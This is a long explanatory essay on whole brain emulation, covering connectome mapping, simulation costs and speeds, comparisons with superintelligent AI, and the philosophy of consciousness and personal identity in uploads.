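In animal studies, researchers first record neurons while the animal is alive and behaving, so they will later know what the copy should do. They then pump chemicals through the brain to fix its structure in place, and remove it. Every method that can map a whole brain's synapses destroys the brain, so a person could not try emulation and then return to their original brain.

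The next difficulty is that some of the brain's wiring is too fine for an ordinary light microscope, which blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometers. Most teams therefore cut the brain into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope.

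Other researchers enlarge the tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. After sixteenfold expansion, a 50-nanometer fiber is 800 nanometers wide, which is wide enough to see with a standard light microscope.

Software then follows each neuron from image to image. A fiber one millimeter long crosses about 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometers apart. If the software had a one in 10,000 chance of losing the fiber at each image, it would make about five mistakes per millimeter and trace fewer than 1% of such fibers correctly. People have to find and repair these mistakes. This work is called proofreading, and it took 33 person-years for the fruit fly's brain.

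Barcodes could help software recover from tracing mistakes. Researchers use viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, which serves as its barcode. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 262,000 (2¹⁸) combinations. If a fiber disappears in a damaged slice, the software can look for the same combination on the other side. The nonprofit E11 Bio found that its barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in mouse tissue. But living cells have to make these proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before preservation. The best viruses injected into the blood reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

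A wiring map also omits most of the chemistry. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little about which receptors it has, and receptors affect how strongly one neuron influences another. Expanded tissue keeps its proteins, and researchers have stained more than 20 kinds in one sample.

All this information goes into a mathematical model of each neuron. In a common simple version, the neuron's voltage *V* follows

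τ × d*V*/d*t* = (*V*_rest − *V*) + *R*(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Here *s* is the signal arriving from another neuron, and *w* is the strength of the connection, which is negative if the connection makes firing less likely. *R* converts the incoming current into voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage *V* drifts back to its resting value. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The map shows which neurons are connected, but *w*, *R* and τ have to be estimated from molecules and recordings, or guessed.

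The finished model needs a body, real or simulated, because a brain's next input depends on what the body has just done. Finally, researchers test the model by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, and by checking whether silencing a neuron in the model has the same effect as silencing the same neuron in the animal.

### How far each animal has got

Zanichelli and colleagues survey five species. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, which is their threshold for a whole brain.

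| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten animals | About 150 neurons | 136 neurons steering a body toward a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | More than 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Single circuits, and one swimming reflex |
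| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Most of the brain, but rarely cell by cell | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter (0.2%), mostly not proofread | Up to 1 million neurons, twice a second | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter (under 0.0001%) | Hundreds of neurons | 86 billion simple neurons, with guessed wiring |

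The worm *C. elegans* is the most discouraging case, because biologists published its wiring in 1986 and nobody can yet turn it into a working simulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. In a 2023 experiment that supports his conclusion, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

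*Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, states that no one has a validated working model of any brain, even a worm's, which has only a few hundred neurons. Advocates have little reason to understate their progress, so this is strong evidence that the field is at an early stage. The worm's brain may be unusually hard to model, though, because most of its neurons do not fire spikes as ours do, and it bends as the worm crawls, which makes recording difficult.

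Researchers have learned more about the fly from its wiring. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu built a model of more than 127,000 of its neurons and 50 million synapses. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used the sending neuron's predicted chemical messenger to determine whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

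That is impressive for such a crude model, but the tests mostly concerned the circuits for feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's are silent until somebody stimulates them. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that praises the result.

At the other extreme, a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from MRI scans in which each point covered 27 cubic millimeters, or about two million neurons. They then tuned the model until its activity resembled similarly coarse brain scans. The project shows that a computer can simulate that many simple units, but the scans were too coarse to capture the wiring that holds a person's memories.

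### Eon's fly

Shiu also works with Eon Systems, a company that hopes to emulate larger brains. In March 2026 Eon released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed while connected to a version of his brain model. Signals from the simulated world stimulated the model's sensory neurons, and its output neurons influenced what the body did next. Some people called the fly the first uploaded animal.

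Critics objected that the brain model did not compute the leg movements. A real fly coordinates its legs largely in the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, and Shiu's model covers only the brain. Eon read the activity of a few neurons that normally send commands to the cord and translated it into instructions such as walking forward or turning. Separate software, not based on the fly's wiring, turned those instructions into steps.

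The video showed that a model based on a connectome can choose among several behaviors while responding to a changing world. It did not show that the wiring produces the movements, or that the model would behave like a fly in situations nobody had prepared it for. A simple hand-written program could also make a virtual fly walk toward sugar. A useful control would be to scramble the connectome and see how much of the behavior remained. A simulated nerve cord could replace the separate software before long, since researchers have now mapped a male fly's brain and cord together.

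### What a map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. Estimates for larger brains differ enormously.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. Nearly all of the difference comes from proofreading. Schons counts on three advances: gels that enlarge tissue twentyfold, E11 Bio's barcodes, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that checks about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour.

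*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the report, uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. The last column of this table shows each total divided by the number of neurons.

| Map | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Wellcome Trust | $7.2–21.3 billion | $103–304 |
| Mouse, summary's threshold | $1 billion | $14 |
| Mouse, Schons | $100 million | $1.40 |
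| Human, at the zebrafish price | $8.6 trillion | $100 |
| Human, summary's threshold | $100 billion | $1.16 |

Schons's figure looks optimistic. At PATHFINDER's stated speed, checking a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would take about 7.4 million hours. If people had to supervise all those hours, $100 million would pay them less than $14 an hour and leave nothing for imaging. The barcodes would have to remove most of the checking, and nobody has used them on a whole brain. Neuroscientists quoted by the McGovern Institute expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

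The human threshold depends on a projection in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) that the price will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Per-neuron prices from small animals can understate the human price, because larger brains have more tissue per neuron. A larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometers of brain per neuron, and a person has about 14,000. If imaging costs the same per cubic micrometer, a human neuron costs about 17 times as much to image as a zebrafish neuron.

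A map of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometers would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Finishing it within ten years would take about 30,000 current electron microscopes. These are problems of money and industrial capacity, and governments could increase both quickly if they wanted a map. More money would help less with the problems that remain once the map is finished.

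### How much detail is enough?

Nobody knows which parts of a brain an emulation can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. Treating groups of neurons as single units would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modeling individual spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸, and modeling the electrical behavior of each neuron's branches would take 10²². If the emulation also had to track how molecular complexes are distributed inside cells, it would need 10³⁰.

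The highest of these figures is a thousand trillion times the lowest. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolism, which corresponds to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ was lower because he asked what it would take to do the brain's tasks. An emulation has to do them the same way one particular brain does, including any inefficient processes that make that person who they are.

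Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists do not agree on what "good enough" means. Some think recordings of brain activity would be enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to determine by experiment how much detail a brain emulation needs. Researchers would collect far more data than they expect to need from a worm, fish or fly, build a very detailed model, and remove one feature at a time. If the model's predictions got no worse without a feature, larger emulations could probably omit it too. This is a sensible plan, but a feature that a worm model can omit might still matter for emulating human language.

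### Working out function from structure

Even a perfect map leaves open how strongly each neuron affects the others, and watching the brain may not answer that. Suppose neuron C receives signals from A and B, and its firing rate is

*C* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B*

If neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together, recordings reveal only the sum of their connection strengths, *w*₁ + *w*₂. Strengths of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as 2 and 2, but the two models predict different responses in C when A fires alone. Longer recordings do not help if A and B never fire separately, so the researcher has to stimulate A alone and measure the response in C.

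In small animals, researchers can do this with light, after altering the animals' genes so that their neurons respond to it. The wiring map also reduces the number of experiments needed. A fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of them are directly connected, which leaves about two million to measure.

Neither microscopes nor electrodes can record the activity of a whole human brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimeters, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.

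Researchers could instead study animals whose brains they can both map and record, and learn a general rule that predicts how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They could then apply the rule to a preserved human brain whose activity was never fully recorded. The Allen Institute, an American research organization that worked on the mouse map, also expects that researchers would have to infer the behavior of some neurons this way to emulate a human brain.

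There is some evidence that such a rule exists. In 2024 another team modeled the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained the unknown values so that the model could detect motion. Many of the model's neurons responded like the real ones. But the team knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT who thinks mind uploading could be possible, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

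The Carboncopies Foundation and a partner have set a simpler test, with a $100,000 prize for the first team that reads a nontrivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. As of December 2025, nobody had won. It is a reasonable hypothesis that a preserved brain's wiring contains a person's memories in readable form, but no one has demonstrated it.

### Why a fixed copy could not learn

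In Shiu's fly model, the strength of each connection is constant. If the simulated fly tastes something that makes it ill, the signal spreads through the network and dies away without changing any of these strengths. If the fly tastes the same food the next day, it will respond as it did the first time.

A network with fixed connections can hold information briefly, but loses it when the network's activity stops. Larval zebrafish have a circuit that keeps their eyes pointing in one direction through continuing activity, and researchers have reproduced this with fixed connection strengths.

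A human emulation of this kind might have all its old memories and be able to hold a conversation, but it would then forget the conversation, like a patient with severe amnesia. It could not learn a new language or get better at its job, and a copy of a child would never grow up. Such a copy would be little use for keeping up with a superintelligence, however fast it ran, because it could not learn anything the superintelligence discovered.

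To learn, the emulation needs rules for changing its connections. In one well-studied rule, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one:

Δ*w* = *A* × e^(−Δ*t*/τ)

Δ*t* is the time between the two spikes, *A* is the largest possible change, and τ is typically tens of milliseconds. If the receiving neuron fires first, the connection usually gets weaker. Real brains have many such rules, and chemicals such as dopamine can alter these rules. Brains also grow new connections and remove old ones over minutes to weeks.

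A preserved brain shows how strong its synapses were at one moment but not how they were changing. Two synapses that look identical may respond differently to the same experience. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers still largely cannot track such structural changes reliably. In every species they examined, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

Small errors in a learning rule would also build up. If a rule strengthened some connections by an extra 0.1% each day, they would be 44% too strong after a year. A copy could pass every test on its first day and then slowly become confused or turn into a different person. Real brains have mechanisms that keep connection strengths in a workable range, and the emulation would have to copy those too.

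The problem may be more manageable than the number of synapses suggests. People inherit the mechanisms of learning, so cells of the same type probably follow similar learning rules in everyone. Scientists might then have to measure each rule once per cell type instead of once per synapse. They could do some of this work on human tissue removed during surgery, which stays alive in a dish for a while.

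### A few decades

Schons found the idea of running a brain on a computer absurd when he first heard people discuss it seriously in 2023. After a year of research, he thinks his readers may live to see a human emulation, "likely in the next few decades". He writes in an essay for Asimov Press that this would take enormous investment and further breakthroughs. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away, and that complete emulations of a fly and a zebrafish were three to eight years away. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so its forecast is not independent.

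Other neuroscientists doubt it. Brown points out that nobody has a list of all the circuits in the human brain. Alan Jasanoff of MIT told the McGovern Institute that he finds it hard to imagine how uploading could be done with current knowledge, though he adds "never say never". His main objection is that a complete map of the brain would not explain why we have feelings. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as a copy, but less to whether the copy could equal a machine, since a copy that reasoned as well as the original would be equally capable whether or not it felt anything.

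His colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper says that she is her body as much as her thoughts. This is partly a view about what makes life worth living. But hormones, hunger and pain also affect how people think, so an emulation without a realistic body might reason differently from the original even if it copied every neuron accurately.

The forecast for small animals is much better supported than the one for people. Researchers have already mapped a fly's brain, stimulated its neurons and connected a model of the brain to a body, so most of the remaining work is to do these things more completely and together. The human forecast depends on a rule for inferring function and on measurements of learning, and nobody has either.

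If the Allen Institute is right, an emulated fly should be created between 2029 and 2034. Real flies can learn within minutes to avoid an odor that comes with an electric shock. If an emulated fly learned this at the same rate, without anyone programming the response, it would be the first good evidence that a copied brain can keep learning.

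## Would an emulated human equal a superintelligence?

Suppose researchers solved these problems and built a faithful emulation of a person that could keep learning. On its first day it would be as clever as the original. Because it would be a computer file, people could copy, pause and back it up, and perhaps run it faster than a brain.

A company that emulated its best engineer could have a hundred fully trained copies of her the next day, if it could pay for the hardware. The copies would not die of old age, so they could keep studying past Yampolskiy's limit of 120 years, though probably not forever. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of their own time they could no longer compete with younger ones.

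Copying a mind does not improve its design. The emulated engineer would still hold about seven items in mind, follow one line of thought at a time and act at about 10 bits per second of subjective time. An emulation without these limits would behave differently from the original, so it would not be a faithful copy.

### The age of em

Hanson's book describes what would happen if emulations, which he calls ems, were cheap. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Competition between copies would push wages down to at most about four times the hardware cost. Most of the pay would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, so a typical worker would be about as exceptional as an Olympic champion is today. The economy might double every few weeks.

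Hanson expects most ems to run about a thousand times faster than a human. He thinks the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, so an employer would pay about the same for a year of thought whether it took a year or 8.8 hours. Ems this fast would have to live near each other. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would feel to them like a tenth of a second, so two ems more than 15 kilometers apart would notice a lag in conversation.

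A million ems at that speed would do a billion years of thinking every year. They would be a speed superintelligence and a collective one, even if none had a better mind than the best living people. But Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which is why employers in his book want so many ems. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove, while nobody has a working emulation of a worm. So the book is a better guide to how ems would compare with ordinary people than with a superintelligence.

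### Copies that accept deletion

Large numbers of copies would be more useful if they worked well together. Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that they could cooperate far more closely than any human team.

Suppose the engineer does her best work in the first hour after breakfast. An organization could save her state at the start of that hour, run a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

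The method works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. All the copies would start with the same loyalties, which the group could check by observing them in staged situations and inspecting their software. It would replace each copy before experience changed that copy's values. Such a group could take risks that would be unthinkable for people. If a war destroyed 90% of its members, it could restore them from saved files once it had enough hardware.

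Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values have larger drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman assumes. Evolution has already made people fairly good at loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal might make them worse at other things, such as thinking flexibly. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. Hanson also expects an organization that keeps restarting one template to innovate less. The version with the best average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind.

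Merging is easy for artificial neural networks, since developers can train many copies of a network separately and average the changes to their weights. Emulations of the same person would begin with identical connections. But brains also learn by growing and removing connections, so after a month in different jobs, two copies would have changed in different places. Nobody knows whether averaging the two brains would preserve both sets of memories or ruin both. Until somebody finds a method, the copies would have to use words to tell each other what they had learned.

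Copies of one person would also share her blind spots. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the estimates of a million copies would reduce the expected squared error by only 10% compared with a single copy. The copies would be most useful for work they could divide among themselves, and an organization made up of them would need different minds to check their judgment.

### Twenty thousand chips for one person

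Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, but a rough 2026 estimate suggests that the first ones would be extremely expensive. Its figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because a single author produced them with help from an AI system, which wrote most of the technical appendices.

The calculation starts from a detailed model that divides each neuron into five connected parts and updates everything 10,000 times a second:

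neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic would take roughly 209,000 H100s. Moving the data would be even harder, because reading every synapse at every step would require the memory bandwidth of about 9 million chips.

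Most of that work is unnecessary because a typical synapse is idle for most of each second. The program can wait until a signal arrives, then calculate all of the synapse's change since the last signal at once. That takes about 100 operations per signal. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, nearly all of it for neurons.

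The author then adjusts for learning, which the original total leaves out, for the overhead of sending signals between chips, and for savings from less precise arithmetic, giving a final range of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Around 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic in the middle case, but they couldn't hold the emulation, because each synapse's current state has to stay in fast memory even while the synapse is idle, and one H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Memory therefore determines the number of chips needed. The table uses the author's rounded figures and a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

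| Weak synapses deleted | Memory needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

A paused emulation would be far cheaper than a running one, since it could be kept in ordinary cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte a month. In the middle case, storing one for a month would cost $40,000, the same as running it for an hour.

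The chips also limit its speed. At human speed, the system has 100 microseconds to finish each step. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for their arithmetic. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic. The estimated limit is therefore about five times real time.

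### Checking the inputs

The estimate takes many of its inputs from the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, who also give 86 billion neurons. The estimate's figure of 170 trillion synapses may be low. The report gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and about 164 trillion for the neocortex alone. That would leave only about 6 trillion for the rest of the brain, which contains most of the neurons. If the true number is 1,000 trillion, the middle case would cost about $235,000 an hour.

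The estimated computation per neuron looks reasonable. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, standard models of a neuron's electrical behavior take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, and the estimate uses 690 for each of the five parts. The assumed firing rate of once a second is also within their range of 0.5 to 4 for resting human neurons, though busy neurons can reach 10 to 20. An average of 10 would probably not require more chips to run the emulation in real time, because the chips bought for their memory have spare computing power, but it might prevent the emulation from running five times faster.

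Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips are now bigger obstacles than processing power. Real simulations have been much slower than the estimate implies, so even a real-time emulation on 20,000 chips is a forecast. The Chinese simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at least 65 times slower than real time. An earlier model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of a Japanese supercomputer. Both used much simpler neurons, although they ran on older hardware.

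### Five times faster or a million?

*Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, estimates a far higher speed. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would take 15 billionths of a second, which is more than a million times faster than a neuron.

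That calculation requires enough hardware to process all the neurons at the same time. In the 2026 estimate, each H100 handles 4.3 million neurons, which have to share its circuits. Hanson expects ems to run on highly parallel hardware designed for the purpose. Early versions of such hardware exist, though nobody yet has a faithful emulation to run on them. Zanichelli and colleagues mention human-scale neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, but think researchers still need to test the machines' strengths and weaknesses.

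Much of the remaining disagreement is about how detailed each neuron has to be. The simplest spiking models need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-part neuron. If the simplest models were good enough, an H100 could finish its share of a step in about a tenth of a microsecond. Communication between chips would then be the main limit, because a signal takes about a microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back, which is as long as a whole step lasts at a hundred times human speed.

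The chips may not need to exchange signals at every step of the simulation, although the 2026 estimate assumes they do. Even the fastest nerve signals take 0.8 milliseconds, or eight steps, to travel 10 centimeters, so chips that simulate parts of the brain that are far apart could communicate less often.

The size of the machine also limits how fast an emulation can run. The fastest nerve fibers carry a signal across 15 centimeters of brain in 1.25 milliseconds, and a cable carries one across a 100-meter hall in half a microsecond. A computer of that size could therefore run at most 2,500 times faster than the brain before signals on its longest connections arrived too late. That would allow Hanson's typical speedup of a thousand times, but a speedup of a million would require hardware not much bigger than a brain. Hanson acknowledges that energy and cooling could lower the top affordable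 speed.

Hanson also thinks memory would matter much less. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports his middle estimate that memory would cost as much as computing only for emulations running at one ten-billionth of human speed. In the 2026 estimate, memory is the main expense even at full human speed. Part of the difference may come from the type of memory, because an extremely slow emulation could use cheap storage, while one running at human speed needs fast memory beside the processors. If memory is the main expense, some extra speed adds almost nothing to the cost. The same 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour whether the emulation runs at human speed or five times faster, so the faster speed cuts the cost of an hour of its thinking to $8,000.

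A very detailed emulation on rented AI chips would plausibly be limited to five times human speed. A thousand times seems possible with special hardware and simpler neuron models, but that depends on how much detail an emulation can omit, which is still unknown.

### How it would compare

An emulation could grasp a superintelligence's ideas only if the original person could have grasped them with unlimited time. Extra centuries would help it understand a proof that takes 200 years to follow, but not an idea that human brains can't form.

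Whether an emulation could keep up with a machine depends on which estimate of its speed is right. If a person working without a break needs a week to check a design that a machine checks in a minute, an emulation running at five times human speed would need about a day and a half. At a thousand times human speed, it would need about ten minutes, which might be fast enough to supervise some of the machine's work.

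An emulation would do worst on cost. An hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that spent three hours on it would cost at least $24,000. Faster and cheaper chips would lower both prices, so the gap would close only if emulations benefited more.

In a contest with AI, emulations would lack the advantage of numbers that Hanson and Shulman expect, because each one needs so much computing power. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The author assumes that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If so, 1% of it could run 20 emulations or at least 25,000 copies of the model. Emulations could still be in charge, because people might trust them with authority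 they would not give an AI. But whoever controlled the data center could pause or delete them, and a thief who copied one could enslave the copy or extract its secrets. Hanson expects most emulations to fear such theft.

### Making a copy smaller

Engineers might shrink an emulation by removing parts that contribute little. Some synapses are much stronger than others, so deleting the weakest 50 to 90% might cut the computer memory needed by a factor of two to ten. The lower estimates in the table depend on this, but nobody has tested it on a detailed simulation of a brain. A synapse that rarely matters might still hold part of a memory that the person would miss.

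A larger saving would come from training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. If that network needed only Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for $30 an hour, which is about the hardware and cost of running one copy of a leading AI model. But 15 chips hold only 1.2 terabytes, so the emulation's memory would have to shrink more than 1,600-fold.

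Zheng and Meister estimate that a person absorbs less than 4 gigabytes of information in a century and inherits less than 1 gigabyte in their genes. If they are right, most of the 2 petabytes is detail about how the brain stores its knowledge, and a smaller network might store the same knowledge. However, nobody knows how to separate those few gigabytes from the rest.

The training data could come from inside the emulation or from its behavior. If each neuron spiked once per second, the emulation would produce 86 billion spikes every second. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers would have plenty of data to train a small network to replace each one. If they could use only the emulated person's behavior, a year of it would give them about 315 million bits. Running the emulation through that year at five times human speed would cost about $70 million.

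Imitating a person's behavior over the next few seconds is probably much easier than imitating how their beliefs and habits change over ten years. A compressed copy might pass every short test and then develop differently from the original. It might also be only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

### Making a copy smarter

An emulation would be easier to experiment on than a living brain. Engineers could read and change any simulated neuron without surgery, and undo a change that went wrong. They could also enlarge the brain without Hofman's wiring problem, because simulated fibers take up no space and programmers can choose how long signals take. In principle, engineers could add a bigger working memory or a direct link to a calculator, but they would face the same difficulty as the designers of implants, since nobody knows how the brain represents a thought or how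 to connect new neurons so that the brain could use them.

Shulman suggests improving emulations by trial and error. An organization could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best students and use them as the template for the next round. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, but a few might be better at their work.

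A search like this could succeed even if most changes do harm. If, for illustration, random changes lowered a copy's IQ by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the best of a thousand altered copies would be about 6 points above the original. But at the middle estimate's prices, running a thousand copies for a month of their own time would cost about $5.8 billion. It would occupy about half the computing power the author expects the world to have at the end of 2026 (20 million H100s) for six days. Compressed copies would make the search far cheaper, but they might not respond to changes as a full emulation would.

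Hanson expects only a limited set of useful "tweaks", because brains are too complicated and poorly understood to reorganize. Even small chemical changes affect living people in ways that are hard to predict. An antidepressant can alter emotions, and sedatives called benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. A change large enough to make someone much smarter could easily change their personality too, and short tests might not reveal the change in personality.

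### A design made for a body

The argument that an emulation would stay behind purpose-built AI is that it would copy a design that evolved for different hardware. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells and run it on about 20 watts. Much of the brain controls a body or does other work that abstract thought doesn't need. An emulation would have to reproduce this design on chips with different strengths and weaknesses. AI developers can choose a design that suits the chips and replace it when they find a better one. They would probably keep improving it while other engineers were still trying to make emulations affordable.

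This argument is strong for faithful copies, but it doesn't prove that an emulation could never catch up. A compressed network would need to keep only the abilities that matter, not the brain's inefficient hardware. Engineers could replace its parts with better software one at a time, testing a backup after each change. The emulated person could also help with the research, or use AI tools as people do now. As Bostrom argues, one form of superintelligence could eventually build another, and an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have plenty of time to work on it.

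Emulations might also benefit from improvements in AI. If researchers discovered a better way for an artificial network to store memories, engineers could try replacing an emulation's memory system with it. After enough replacements, the emulation could match any AI made from the same parts, but the parts copied from the original brain would do very little of the thinking.

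## Would the mind that kept up still be the same person?

People who say that "we" can keep up with a superintelligence rarely explain who "we" are. Strad, a recent graduate who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds hope in the idea that "AI will become a part of us" instead of replacing us. That is comforting only if the people who start the merger survive it. An emulated person might not survive if engineers replaced most of their mind with better software.

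In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious, meaning there would be something it is like to be that upload, and separately whether it would be the same person as the original. An upload could be conscious and still be someone else, as an identical twin is.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Biological theorists think only living tissue can produce consciousness, so an emulation would have no experiences, however well it talked. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a faithful emulation would almost certainly be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He concedes that nobody can explain how a computer could have experiences, but points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce them either.

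Chalmers asks what would happen if tiny devices replaced a person's neurons one at a time, each responding to its neighbors exactly as the old neuron did. The person would behave as before and keep saying they were conscious. If the devices can't support consciousness, it must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would take the person from full experience to none. If it faded, the person might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely praising the colors of a sunset. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the person would remain conscious throughout.

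A biological theorist can accept that the person's experience fades. The devices reproduce whatever the neurons would have made the person say, so praising the sunset is no evidence that the person still sees its colors. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind, so people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. But those patients' brains no longer work normally, while the person in Chalmers's example reasons perfectly well, which makes the mistake much stranger. His argument gives functionalism good support but doesn't prove it.

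The argument also covers only emulations that do exactly what the brain did. If engineers gave an emulation a better memory system, the new part would not duplicate the old one, and Chalmers's reasoning would no longer assure us that the emulation stayed conscious. In an excerpt from *Artificial You* (2019) in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that if chips can't be conscious, people who replaced the wrong parts of their brains would become "zombies", who act as before but experience nothing. A zombie could still win every contest against a machine without experiencing any benefit from winning.

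### Three views of survival

Suppose that emulations are conscious. Whether a person survives as one depends on what makes somebody the same person over time.

On the bodily view, a person survives as long as their living brain or body does. On the psychological view, they survive as long as their memories, intentions and character continue, with each state caused by earlier ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted a version of the psychological view but concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

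In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) explains Parfit's reasoning by comparing people to nations. Once historians have listed everything that changed in England in 1066 and everything that stayed the same, there is no further fact about whether it was still the same nation, only a choice about how to use the words. Most people feel their own case is different. If surgeons replaced half of your brain with circuits, it seems either you would wake up or somebody else would. Parfit thought this could be true only if people had something like an indivisible soul, and he did not believe in souls.

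The table applies the three views to the cases that writers on uploading discuss most.

| Case | Bodily view | Psychological view | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner destroys the brain and a computer runs the copy | The person dies | The person survives | What matters continues |
| A computer runs a copy while the original lives | Only the original is the person | Both carry on the person's psychology, but they can't both be that person | What matters continues in both |
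| Devices replace the neurons one by one | The person dies, though it is hard to say when | The person survives | What matters continues |

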